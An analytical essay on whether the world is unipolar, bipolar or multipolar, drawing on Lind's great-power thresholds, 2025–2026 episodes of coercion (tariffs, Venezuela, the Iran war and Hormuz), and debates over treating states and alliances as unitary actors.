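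Only China and the United States pass all four thresholds, and China is above the top of both economic ranges. The median great power had about a quarter of the leader's GDP, so whether China will overtake the United States has little bearing on whether it is already a great power.

Lind also compares China with the Soviet Union, which is generally accepted as a pole. At its peak, the Soviet Union's GDP was 44 percent of America's. China's is 130 percent, and its composite score is more than double the Soviet one. The Soviet Union was ahead only in military spending, which equalled America's and took as much as 14 percent of Soviet GDP. China's military spending is about 2 percent of its GDP, so it could spend far more.

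Brooks and Wohlforth had already answered this comparison by arguing that the Red Army matched the American military in a way that China's does not. It was stationed in the middle of Europe, close to a large part of the world's industry, and weapons were then simple enough for a weaker economy to copy quickly. Lind answers that the Soviet Union could not have beaten the American surface fleet in the Atlantic or won an air battle over the Mediterranean. The United States had command of the commons throughout the Cold War, and people still called the world bipolar. If this is right, Chinese weakness on the open ocean can't show that the world is unipolar, and the comparison has to depend on the regions each rival could threaten. Lind thinks the United States would have great difficulty getting effective forces into East Asia during a war, while Brooks and Wohlforth think China can't push beyond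 the island chain running from Japan to the Philippines as long as the US Navy stays in Asia.

Doubts about Chinese statistics make little difference to her result. If China's GDP were half what she reports, it would still be 65 percent of America's, nearly four times the threshold.

### Why the others fall short

Japan and Germany fall short on military strength. Lind puts Japan's military spending at 5 percent of America's and its personnel at 18 percent. Germany's figures are 7 and 14 percent. To reach 23 percent of what the United States spent in 2024, Germany would have to spend about 4.5 percent of its GDP and Japan about 5.3 percent. Germany could conceivably do so, because NATO members have pledged to reach 5 percent by 2035, as Mohan notes, though that total includes some civilian infrastructure. Germany would still need about six times as many soldiers.

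Russia has enough economic output to qualify as a great power but falls below both military thresholds. Lind adds that a great power would have defeated Ukraine, but this is a poor test, because the United States failed to defeat North Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan while both were superpowers.

India meets the thresholds for GDP and personnel, but Lind puts its composite score at 6 percent and its military spending at most at about a tenth of America's. The composite score has since risen to about 8 percent on the IMF's 2026 figures, which is right at the threshold, although Lind's conversion into 1990 dollars would make it a little lower. She considers India the most likely third great power and points out that such scores can change fast. China's was 2 percent in 1990 and passed 8 percent twelve years later.

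### Testing Lind's method

A method that starts from the historians' list can't correct errors in it, and the list is weakest for the period that matters most. It includes six great powers between 1950 and 1990, when the world was supposedly bipolar. One of them is China, whose composite score was 2 percent in 1990. Lind acknowledges that scholars disagree about this period. Waltz, for example, counted only the two superpowers.

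So a state that passes Lind's thresholds is a great power in the sense that France was in 1970, and France was not a pole. To conclude that the world is bipolar, Lind needs a second step. Following the political scientists Hans Morgenthau and Øystein Tunsjø, she defines superpowers as states that are among the strongest in the world and far ahead of the next strongest. China and the United States fit this definition well. But she derives no threshold from history for how large the gap must be, so her conclusion that there are two superpowers relies on judgement.

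The Cold War's lesser great powers also lower the thresholds. They and the Soviet Union make up as many as 25 of her 76 economic comparisons. Britain, France and West Germany each spent less than 23 percent of what the United States spent on its military for most of those years, so they probably account for much of the bottom quarter that sets the spending threshold. Without them, that threshold would rise, possibly above China's 32 percent. China's economic scores are high enough to stay above the economic thresholds after any such change.

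The thresholds are also strict because each one excludes the lowest-scoring quarter of the cases that historians accept as great powers. A state must pass all four, so at least a quarter of those cases fail overall, and probably more. Russia and India therefore fall short of a standard that many past great powers also failed to meet. The count of two depends both on the low economic thresholds, which China passes comfortably, and on the requirement to pass all four, which excludes the others.

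The result also depends on how prices are treated, because Lind compares GDP at purchasing power parity but military spending at market exchange rates. If Russian and Indian military spending were adjusted by the same factor as their GDP, each would be about 40 percent of American spending, well past the threshold. India would then be at or above the threshold on all four measures. This adjustment is certainly too generous for advanced weapons, and Lind could object that it is unfair to adjust today's spending when her historical figures are unadjusted. Still, India's exclusion is much less secure than the gap between 9 percent and 23 percent suggests.

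### Several great powers

Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center calls the emerging system "unbalanced multipolarity". The United States and China are well ahead, but several middle powers are strong and independent enough to shape events. The center's *Assumption Testing* examines whether the world is becoming multipolar and whether, as is commonly believed, this would be more dangerous for the United States.

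Lind herself supplies some of the best evidence for this position, reporting that middle powers' share of world GDP rose from about 15 percent in 1990 to about 30 percent in 2022, and their share of military spending from about 7 percent to about 15 percent. Some of them also matter more in their own regions than worldwide totals suggest. In *The unipolarity question*, Staniland (2023) explains that he rejected unipolarity in the *Foreign Affairs* survey partly because China and India have become dramatically stronger in particular regions over the past 20 or 30 years.

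Lind replies that having influential middle powers does not change the number of great powers. Brooks and Wohlforth would add that a third pole has to be comparable in power to the first two. Ashford's side can point out that power was unevenly divided in past multipolar systems too. India's GDP at purchasing power parity is 59 percent of America's, a higher share than the Soviet Union ever reached. But India is much poorer per person than the Soviet Union was and spends a far smaller share of its output on arms.

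Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, argues in the *Long Unipolar Moment* debate that power now depends heavily on who controls critical resources and on how countries cooperate informally. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, Japan organised a successor with the remaining members. Kausikan concludes that the world is multipolar because countries see that they have choices and act on them. But countries also had choices in the 1990s, as Pakistan showed when it tested its nuclear weapons. Kausikan is describing limits on how far great powers can control other countries, and those limits exist however many great powers there are.

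### What officials mean by "multipolar"

Politicians often use "multipolar" to describe a world they want rather than one that already exists. The Quincy Institute's *America Is Too Scared of the Multipolar World* (2023) reports that Hubert Védrine, a French foreign minister, described the whole of French foreign policy as an effort to create a world "composed of several poles".

Even governments that favour multipolarity disagree about what it means, according to *Multipolarities*, a German study of seven countries (Heiduk, Müller and colleagues, 2026). For Russia's leaders, it means the end of American hegemony and the break-up of the West as a political group. China's leaders want a gradual change to what they call an "equal and orderly multipolar world", with the United Nations at its centre. Heiduk and colleagues note that China has nevertheless blocked permanent Security Council seats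 for India, Japan, Germany and Brazil. India's leaders hope multipolarity will give India more freedom of action, and think the transition is under way but incomplete. Turkey's decision-makers increasingly say that it is complete. Most members of Indonesia's government see the world as bipolar, and most of the country's policymakers worry that a multipolar one would bring rival spheres of influence.

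Chinese scholars don't all agree with their government that the world is multipolar. Yan dated the start of a bipolar world to 2019 in an article, and later told *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the world was becoming bipolar. Lind lists Qin Yaqing among the scholars who see a multipolar world. China's government has a reason to prefer Qin's description, since it wants support from India, Brazil and South Africa and would gain little by telling them that there are only two great powers.

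American officials long avoided the term "multipolar". In January 2025 Marco Rubio, the new secretary of state, told the interviewer Megyn Kelly that unipolarity had been "an anomaly" and that a world of several great powers was bound to return. He named China and "to some extent Russia", according to the magazine Responsible Statecraft. In his *Statement before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2026), Rubio called the United States "the most powerful country on Earth" and said that it should lead the world. The two statements don't conflict, because a country can be the strongest of several great powers. Mohan thinks the Trump administration finds the idea of multipolarity useful because one great power among several has less duty to look after other countries.

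### Where to set the bar

Beckley and Lind use the same composite formula and get broadly similar scores for China. Beckley concluded that China lags far behind the United States, while Lind concluded that it is stronger than most great powers of the past two centuries. Both conclusions are true, and they conflict only if one of them is used to decide what counts as a pole.

| Standard for a pole | Poles today | Difficulty |
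|---|---|---|
| Mohan: able to shape the international system in every main way | 1 | The Soviet Union would probably fail |
| Brooks and Wohlforth: roughly comparable with the strongest state | 1 | Austria-Hungary and Italy would fail |
| Lind: past all four thresholds and far ahead of the next state | 2 | Many accepted great powers would miss a threshold |
| Shifrinson: able to affect leading states' decisions and fight them creditably | 2 or more | Ukraine and North Korea might pass |
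| Kausikan: able to make and act on its own strategic choices | Many | Every period would be multipolar |

The choice of standard depends partly on the purpose of the count. A low bar is suitable for finding which countries could fight a long war against the United States, while a high bar is better for finding which could take over its role in the world.

The United States remains the strongest state wherever the threshold for a great power is set, as Shifrinson and Kausikan accept, though its lead has shrunk since the 1990s. China is second, well ahead of any other state.

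Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts, such as how large China's economy is and how long China would need to build a navy that could fight far from its own coast. Brooks and Wohlforth think the navy would take decades. The forecasts for India could both be right, because they use different thresholds. Lind thinks India could become a great power in the medium term, which would mean passing 8 percent of America's composite score. Brooks and Wohlforth think it can't join the top league until much later this century, but by that they mean becoming roughly America's equal.

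Scholars could also judge the counts by how well they predict behaviour. In the multipolar systems before 1945, great powers switched sides among themselves, and one switch could suddenly upset the balance. Little of that happens now, which is evidence against multipolarity in the old sense. The evidence is less decisive on whether there are one or two poles. When the United States raised tariffs on nearly everyone in 2025, most large economies gave way, which fits a single pole, but China retaliated and got negotiations, which fits two. Lind predicts that small countries near either power will lose the option of staying friendly with both. If most of East Asia is still trading heavily with China and relying on American protection ten years from now, her account will look much weaker.

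## What can the strongest states make others do?

In 2025 most of America's trading partners accepted higher tariffs with little protest, and in January 2026 American forces seized the president of Venezuela. At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and nine months later Iran was still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The United States has far more resources than Venezuela or Iran, but the control those resources gave it depended on what it demanded and who had to carry out the demand.

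### The tariffs of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on goods from nearly every country. He wanted other governments to open their markets, invest in American industry and accept the tariffs without retaliating. Most large economies gave way. The EU settled for a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States, and Mohan reports that its leaders cited their need for American support in the war in Ukraine. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and gave Washington leeway over how to spend it. India faced a 25 percent tariff, plus another 25 percent for buying Russian oil. Its government refused many American demands but took care not to quarrel in public.

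The governments that conceded most were allies that rely on American forces for their defence. India relies on them much less and conceded less.

Trump also wanted factories to return to the United States, which foreign governments could not have ensured even by complying fully with his demands. Kupchan writes in *Between Two Orders*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the tariffs are failing to bring manufacturing jobs home. Even when a government signs a trade agreement, companies decide where to build factories, and they also have to consider wages, suppliers and whether the tariff will still exist in five years.

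China retaliated, and by mid-April the American tariff on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and the Chinese tariff on American goods 125 percent. China's control of rare earths was more effective than its tariffs. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply of these 17 metals, which are used in the magnets inside electric motors, missiles and many other products. From April its exporters needed a government licence to sell seven of the metals abroad. In October the government announced much broader controls, which would have covered some goods made in other countries with Chinese materials.

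Mohan says the restrictions forced Washington to negotiate. When Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea at the end of October, China agreed to suspend the newer controls for a year. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff imposed over fentanyl and suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China kept the licences it had introduced in April. But Mohan notes that China could not make the United States lift many of its older sanctions, including the controls on advanced chips. The two countries could hurt each other enough to force a truce, but neither could make the other give up its main export controls.

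### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of leverage in a 2019 article, "Weaponized Interdependence". They argue that economic networks grow unevenly. A payment system becomes more useful to each bank as more banks join it, so most banks end up on the same one, and the traffic runs through a few hubs. Many economists and officials had instead expected trade to make countries depend on one another more or less equally, so that all of them would hesitate to break the connection.

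A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see into every cell. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

SWIFT, the bank messaging network, is a Belgian cooperative that serves more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over payment records, and could enforce the order because SWIFT kept a data centre in Virginia. American investigators could then trace money moving between banks in other countries.

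In 2012, under American pressure, the EU barred SWIFT from serving blacklisted Iranian banks, and Iran had great difficulty getting paid for its oil. An EU embargo and American sanctions on Iran's customers came into force at about the same time, and Iranian oil exports fell by roughly half. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and most of its banks rejoined SWIFT the next year. It's hard to separate the effect of the SWIFT ban from that of the other sanctions.

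Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored American sanctions. SWIFT, a European company, suspended Iranian banks again, although European governments opposed his decision. Britain, France and Germany tried to build a substitute called INSTEX. A European importer would pay a European exporter, and an Iranian importer would pay an Iranian exporter, so no money had to move between Europe and Iran. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Most European companies did far more business in the United States than in Iran and would not risk losing their American business.

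INSTEX failed, but the reason for building it applies to any country that relies on a hub it does not control. Each time a government cuts someone off from a hub, its other users see that the same could happen to them. Russia and China have both built their own payment networks. In *American Power*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Wu (2026) argues that frequent use of the dollar as a weapon, together with rising federal debt, will erode the benefits the United States gets from the dollar's position, such as cheap borrowing. That erosion has been slow so far because a rival currency has to attract people who prefer to use what everyone else uses.

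Rare earths may be easier to replace. Many countries have deposits, and a government that is worried enough can pay for mines and refineries, although they take years to build. China's controls gave the United States and its allies a strong reason to pay for them, so the threat will probably work less well each time China uses it.

### Venezuela and Greenland

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and took him to New York for trial. China and Russia condemned the operation as a violation of Venezuelan sovereignty, but Mohan writes that neither could respond meaningfully. Trump left the rest of the government in place and worked with it to secure American influence and energy interests and to pull Venezuela away from China and Russia.

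The United States came closer to directing Venezuela than it did to directing any other country in this period. It succeeded partly because it asked for little. Maduro's former subordinates could keep their offices by cooperating, so a few hundred people had good reason to do what Washington wanted, and American troops did not have to occupy any territory.

Trump also demanded ownership of Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO ally. According to Mohan, Trump indicated that full control of the island mattered more to him than preserving the alliance. In January he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had opposed him. Within days he withdrew the threat, after talks with NATO's secretary general, and said he would not take the island by force. Denmark still held it when Mohan's essay appeared in February.

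Denmark could not have defeated an American invasion of Greenland. But the United States already had a base there and broad military rights under a 1951 treaty, so owning the island would have added little to American security, while seizing it could have driven away most of America's allies. That is probably a large part of why Trump backed down, though falling share prices and objections from his own party may have mattered too.

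### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials gave several aims, including regime change and preventing Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him and the state went on fighting. Removing the leader had worked in Venezuela, where the remaining officials could keep their positions by cooperating. Iran's officials had no such assurance, because the United States wanted them to give up the programmes they relied on for protection and at times seemed to want them removed from power.

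Iran answered by attacking merchant ships and laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through the strait. Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, rose as high as $126 a barrel. On 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but the truce broke down on 8 July after Iranian attacks on commercial ships. The American blockade resumed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level since Iran war* (2026).

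Oil exports have recovered much better than shipping. Florence Tan (2026) reported in *Middle East Crude Oil Exports Exceed Pre-War Levels But Attacks Increase* that crude exports from the Middle East were above pre-war levels on four of the last seven days of September. But in mid-November, Schuler (2026) reported in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* that roughly 65 percent fewer vessels were using the Strait of Hormuz than before the war.

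Both figures can be right, because much of the oil now avoids the strait. Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to Yanbu on the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates has one to Fujairah, outside the Gulf. API, the American oil industry's trade association, reports in *Alternative routes have helped keep some Middle East crude oil exports moving* that loadings at the two ports more than doubled after March, to about 5.8 million barrels a day. If loadings hold steady, the region's exports can return to near their 2025 level with only about 12 million barrels a day passing through Hormuz, compared with 15 or 16 million before the war. Crude has also recovered faster than other cargoes. In October, Kpler's *Hormuz reopening no longer hinges on a US-Iran deal* (2026) put refined products such as diesel about 50 percent behind, and the company no longer expected the strait to reopen fully within six months.

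The oil that does go through the strait often travels in secret. An analyst told ABC News that smaller tankers cross with their tracking systems switched off, then transfer their cargo to larger tankers on the other side. Iran has responded with more attacks. A British maritime monitoring centre counted 53 incidents in and around the strait from March to September, then 31 in October and about 19 in the first 18 days of November.

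Farrell and Newman's logic about hubs in financial networks also applies to a physical chokepoint such as a strait. Iran could hurt the whole world because so many countries needed one narrow passage. But Iran had threatened the passage for decades, which gave its neighbours a reason to build ways around it. Saudi Arabia built its pipeline in the 1980s, during the Iran-Iraq war, and the Emirates opened theirs in 2012. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, is studying more export routes and more storage overseas, according to its head. On 2 December Brent crude stood at $96.30 a barrel, even though Iran's Revolutionary Guard said five tankers had struck mines in two days.

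Neither side has got what it asked for. In August, Iran's conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz included compensation and an end to sanctions and military threats, according to MarineLink's *Iran Ties Hormuz Reopening to US Concessions* (2026). By early December, Iran had obtained none of these.

The United States has failed to secure safe passage through the strait or settle the nuclear question. *Trump says no Iran deal* (Croucher, 2026) reports that UN inspectors could not verify what had become of about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran held in 2025. In November Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told the other G7 members that Trump had considered both a deal and a return to full-scale war, but had chosen to keep strangling Iran's economy instead. Rubio asked them to help guard shipping, and none committed. On 1 December Trump said that the United States was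 "not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form", according to *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Qatar was still trying to revive the talks.

The blockade could still succeed. Rubio argues that Iran's government will eventually be unable to pay its security forces. But Iran has lived under severe sanctions for much of the past two decades, and its government has usually let ordinary people bear the hardship.

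### Russia's war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, demanding that it disarm and stay out of NATO. Russian troops tried to take Kyiv, the capital, but withdrew from the area after about five weeks. Russia has since occupied roughly a fifth of Ukraine. In September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four provinces, none of which it fully controlled at the time.

Russia had more than three times Ukraine's population and roughly ten times its economic output when the war began. Ukrainians fought because they thought their country's independence was at stake, and the United States and European countries sent them weapons, money and intelligence. Russia's nuclear arsenal helped keep NATO troops out of the war but could not make Ukraine surrender.

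The United States has been unable to end the war either. Trump said during his 2024 campaign that he could end it within a day, but he had not done so by December 2026, despite having a great deal of leverage over Ukraine. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* notes that he has not asked Congress to fund military aid for Ukraine since taking office and has required European countries to pay for new American weapons. He could weaken Ukraine's position by withholding support, but a settlement also required Russia's agreement.

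### Punishment and direction

The United States can punish almost any country, but it cannot make every country do what it wants. A tariff or a blockade requires only that American customs officers or sailors obey the president. Changing what another country does is harder because people in that country must act, and often keep acting for years after the pressure has eased.

A government will usually give way only if it expects refusal to be worse than compliance. Japan agreed to pay for investments in the United States because that was cheaper than losing sales in its largest export markets. Ukraine's government refused Russia's demands because complying might have ended the state, which it considered worse than even a terrible war.

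The government must also believe that the punishment will stop if it complies. Iran has good reason to doubt this, because the United States restored sanctions in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear agreement. A stronger blockade does not remove that doubt and may add to it.

Even punishment has limits. The United States can blockade Iran, but it does not have enough ships to blockade ten such countries at once. If the United States punishes China, it loses access to materials its own factories need. A military attack on any nuclear-armed state could bring nuclear retaliation.

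A list of crises understates American control because it omits governments that do what the United States wants before it threatens them. The tariff agreements overstate that control, since they required only concessions that governments could tolerate. A country that accepts a 15 percent tariff might still refuse to send its navy to Hormuz, as the G7 allies did.

### American dominance or shared primacy?

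Mohan takes the weak resistance to Washington in 2025 and early 2026 as proof that the United States is still the only pole. He thinks power is spread among more countries than in the 1990s, but that this makes it harder for them to act together against the United States.

Mohan's essay appeared eleven days before the attack on Iran. He wrote that the main constraints on the United States were domestic, and that a shift to the Democrats in the 2026 midterm elections or a foreign quagmire might restrain Trump. Both have now happened. The war has dragged on, and in November the Republicans lost control of Congress, partly because of the war's unpopularity and its effect on prices. Mohan also wrote that Trump had avoided the troubles of Iraq and Afghanistan by setting narrow objectives, which was true of Venezuela but not of the war on Iran. Still, neither China nor Russia entered the war on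 Iran's side, which supports his claim that no rival power is able or willing to stop the United States by force.

The Ideas Letter presents the war as evidence of American decline, citing the failure to change Iran's regime and poor results in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. It predicts a world with two superpowers (the United States and China) above three great powers (India, Russia and the European Union), with most of them dominating their own regions.

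These failures are weak evidence of decline because some began when American power was near its peak. The United States failed to control Iraq after 2003, when almost everyone called the world unipolar.

The two essays also explain China's inaction differently. According to the Ideas Letter, China did little about Venezuela and Iran because it accepts that great powers will dominate certain regions and expects the same freedom near Taiwan. Mohan thinks China could not have done much in Venezuela, and that the United States does not intend to concede Asia. China's behaviour so far fits both accounts. A crisis over Taiwan would distinguish between them, since only the Ideas Letter's account implies that the United States would stand aside.

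Yang (2026), in *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?*, reports an argument by Da Wei of Tsinghua University that American hegemony through institutions is ending but American national power is not declining. This view fits the evidence better than simple decline. Da Wei thinks the United States now leads by coercion and bargaining, and that China has neither the will nor the capacity to take its former place. If he is right, the United States could keep winning individual disputes while losing some of the cooperation it used to get without asking. Kupchan likewise says that Trump's unilateralism is unsettling allies as well as adversaries.

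Other writers think that the United States now shares first place with China. People sometimes call this a "G2", by analogy with the G7, and Trump used the term before meeting Xi in 2025. He visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. Tan Dawn Wei (2026), in *A bipolar world is taking shape*, writes that China's rise has brought the world closer to a two-power system, and reports that Xi proposed regular military dialogue and better communication in a crisis. Yu Jie (2026) of the London think tank Chatham House, in *America, China and the Evolving New World Order*, writes more cautiously that the United States is still the most powerful country but that China is emerging as an architect of the international order, through new institutions, technical standards and infrastructure abroad.

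The September visit ended with a pledge to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to Kishore Mahbubani and Li Li in The Straits Times' *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (2026). They want the two countries to coordinate and lead on global problems but reject "co-hegemony".

The meetings between Trump and Xi are good evidence that each government sees the other as too strong to coerce, but they do little to show that the two can run the world together, because a pledge between them does not bind anyone else. Both had strong reasons to want the Strait of Hormuz open, because the United States was fighting over it and about a third of China's oil had come through it before the war. The two leaders met twice during the crisis in the strait, yet the number of attacks on shipping reached its highest level of the war in the month after the second meeting.

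## Does a large state or an alliance count as one actor?

The American blockade of Iran continued after the president's party lost control of Congress in November 2026. Saying that "the United States" is blockading Iran treats 342 million people as if they shared one set of aims and decisions. Scholars call this treating the state as a unitary actor. The shorthand is usually harmless, but it leaves out who holds power within the state, which matters when the question is who might dominate the world. If the United States or China ever did, the people in charge might be an elected government, a ruling party, or one man and his guards.

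### States as agents

Most scholars of international relations write about states as if they were people with beliefs and interests, though when pressed they usually call this a useful fiction. In *The state as person in international theory*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2004) argues that this description is partly true, because states really do have purposes. He doesn't think they have feelings. He writes that if the world is made only of physical stuff, a state can at most resemble a beehive and cannot be conscious.

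His main reason is that theories that treat states as having purposes work well, which would be a miracle if states had none. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people can also predict where a flood will go by supposing that water wants to reach the lowest point, even though water has no wants.

Wendt does better against the opposing view, that a state's intentions are only those of its members added together. He collects five objections:

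- Describing the members as citizens already assumes the state they belong to.
- A group can intend something that none of its members intends, for example when they all go along with a policy to avoid a quarrel.
- An intention can survive a complete change of membership.
- No individual can wage a war or impose sanctions alone.
- People can intend only what they can control, and no individual controls what a whole group does.

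The last objection is doubtful, since a president who orders a blockade and expects the navy to obey surely intends the blockade. The point that intentions can outlast the people who formed them is stronger. An American soldier in Germany in 1985 was carrying out a policy made before he was born, by people who had nearly all left office or died.

Wendt thinks some groups are agents to a greater degree than others. States and multinational companies have a central authority that can bind their members. The European Union has many institutions but is decentralised, so he considers it less capable of acting as an agent.

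### The discursive dilemma

Philosophers have a more exact argument that a group's view can differ from its members' views. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) illustrates it with three judges deciding whether to grant a retrial. The law requires a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or the police forced a confession, and a judge can justify voting for one only on those grounds.

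| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict one another, a problem called the discursive dilemma. If the court adopted the majority view on every question, it would order a retrial while denying both possible grounds for one.

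To act consistently, the court has to overrule a majority of its judges on at least one question. It can vote on the two grounds and let those votes decide the retrial, which means refusing a retrial that two of the three judges want. Or it can vote only on the retrial and order one, which commits it to at least one ground that two of the three judges reject. Legislatures face the same problem when one majority votes for more spending, another for lower taxes and another against borrowing.

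Christian List and Pettit made the dilemma central to their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, they argue that real groups in this position behave as an agent would, by keeping their collective judgements rational, and are therefore responsible for what they do. For instance, a government that has committed itself to a treaty may have to reject a later proposal that conflicts with it, even if most of its ministers like the proposal.

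One objection is that members can manipulate the procedure. Suppose the court votes on the grounds for a retrial, and Judge A badly wants one. He can vote that the confession was forced even though he doesn't believe it. His vote and Judge B's honest one make a majority, so the court orders the retrial. Someone who treated the court as a single mind would ask why it came to believe the confession was forced, when the explanation is that Judge A lied. So a group's decisions may be consistent and still need to be explained by looking at its individual members.

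Another way to avoid the dilemma is to have only one voter. Thomas Hobbes thought that people form a state by authorising a sovereign to decide for all of them. If the sovereign is one man, the state's decisions are as consistent as his. But the group then has no view of its own, and saying that such a state dominated the world would just mean that its ruler did.

### One blockade, three explanations

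In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. The political scientist Graham Allison explained Kennedy's choice in three ways, first in a 1969 article and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

In the rational actor model, the United States is a single decision-maker that weighs its options and takes the best one. In this model, it chose a blockade during the Cuban missile crisis because doing nothing would have looked weak and an invasion would have meant fighting some 20,000 Soviet troops. A blockade was firmer than a protest but milder than an attack, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away.

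In the organisational process model, leaders choose among plans that large organisations have prepared by routine. Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" air strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. The Air Force, which already had plans for attacking Cuba, offered a bombardment of about 500 sorties. It said it could promise no more than 90 percent success with a smaller strike, because it classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed they might move. A week later, civilian experts worked out that moving and reassembling them would take six days. On this account, Kennedy settled for a blockade partly because the Air Force had misclassified the missiles.

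In the bureaucratic politics model, the blockade resulted from bargaining. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared nuclear war and argued for a blockade. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, thought a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, sided with them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the CIA wanted an air strike, but the president trusted the other three more, and they persuaded the rest of the group or wore it down.

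These explanations can all be true at once. Kennedy could have chosen sensibly from bad information after listening mostly to people he liked. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The historical evidence has also changed since Allison first wrote. The main accounts then came from Kennedy's aides, who concealed that Robert Kennedy had privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition in 1999, but the historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that it still does not explain the crisis.

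Allison's smaller findings are stronger evidence against treating a state as one actor. On 4 October, officials approved a flight over western Cuba, but it did not take place until 14 October, in part because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing over who should fly the plane. Kennedy agreed to move the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from the time and place of the first boarding that the Navy had left its ships where they were, though he admitted this was partly speculation.

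However, the government did act as one on the largest question, whether to invade Cuba. The Joint Chiefs wanted to invade, but they lost the argument and did not. Allison showed that a state's decision may not come from a single mind, but everyone in the state can still carry it out. In an attempt to dominate the world, whether people obeyed the decision would matter more than how it was reached.

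### Tests for a single actor

To dominate others as one actor, a group would need a single chain of command over its armed forces, since otherwise some of them might not join a fight. For its dominance to last, its aims would have to survive a change of leader. It would also have to be able to stop its own parts from acting alone. The Soviet Union nearly failed to do this in 1962, when the decision whether to launch a nuclear torpedo was made aboard a submarine without Moscow's involvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recalls how an officer named Arkhipov had to persuade his captain, who wrongly believed that war had broken out, not to launch it.

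| | One chain of command over force | Aims that outlast a leader | Can stop its parts from acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, under the president | Sometimes | Mostly |
| China | Yes, under the Communist Party | Mostly, since 1978 | Mostly |
| European Union | No | Mostly | In trade, but not in war |
| NATO | Only for forces its members lend | Yes, on defending members | No |

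The United States has a clear chain of command, and the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, but its aims are less steady. Although nine presidents in a row, from Harry Truman to George H. W. Bush, tried to contain the Soviet Union, Barack Obama made a nuclear agreement with Iran, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden tried to revive it, and Trump then went to war with Iran. A state that reverses itself every four or eight years could still conquer another country quickly, but it would have trouble running a world order that took decades to build.

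China's armed forces answer to a commission of the Communist Party, which Xi Jinping chairs. Every party leader since 1949 has claimed Taiwan, although the party reversed its economic policy after Mao Zedong died. The party's control over the armed forces is harder to judge from outside. In January 2011 the air force flew a new stealth fighter while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing, and Gates thought afterwards that China's civilian leaders had not known about the flight. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. Xi could evidently remove one of his most senior generals, which is a sign of control, but he presumably did not trust the general.

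The European Union is one actor in trade, where its Commission negotiates for all 27 members. In foreign policy, each government can veto most important decisions. Hungary used its veto to hold up €50 billion in aid for Ukraine for about seven weeks from December 2023. The EU also could not order its members to take the same side when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Britain, then a member, sent troops, while France and Germany led the opposition.

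NATO could probably act as one if Russia invaded Poland, but its members have never agreed to act as one in general. It has a military commander, always an American, but he commands only the forces that the 32 members assign to him. If someone attacks a member, the treaty lets each of the others decide how to respond, obliging it to take "such action as it deems necessary". France pulled its forces out of NATO's command in 1966 and rejoined the command in 2009, but stayed in the alliance throughout. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil.

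### Counting allies together

The number of great powers changes a good deal if allies count as one actor. Lind's thresholds show how much, especially the military spending threshold, which is 23 percent of what the leading state spends. The figures below use SIPRI's estimates for 2024.

| Who counts as one actor | Military spending, as a percentage of the leader's | Great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Each state separately | China 31 | 2 |
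| The EU as one state, everyone else separately | EU 37, China 31 | 3 |
| United States, EU and Japan together | China 22 | 1 |
| United States, EU and Japan together; China and Russia together | China and Russia 33 | 2 |

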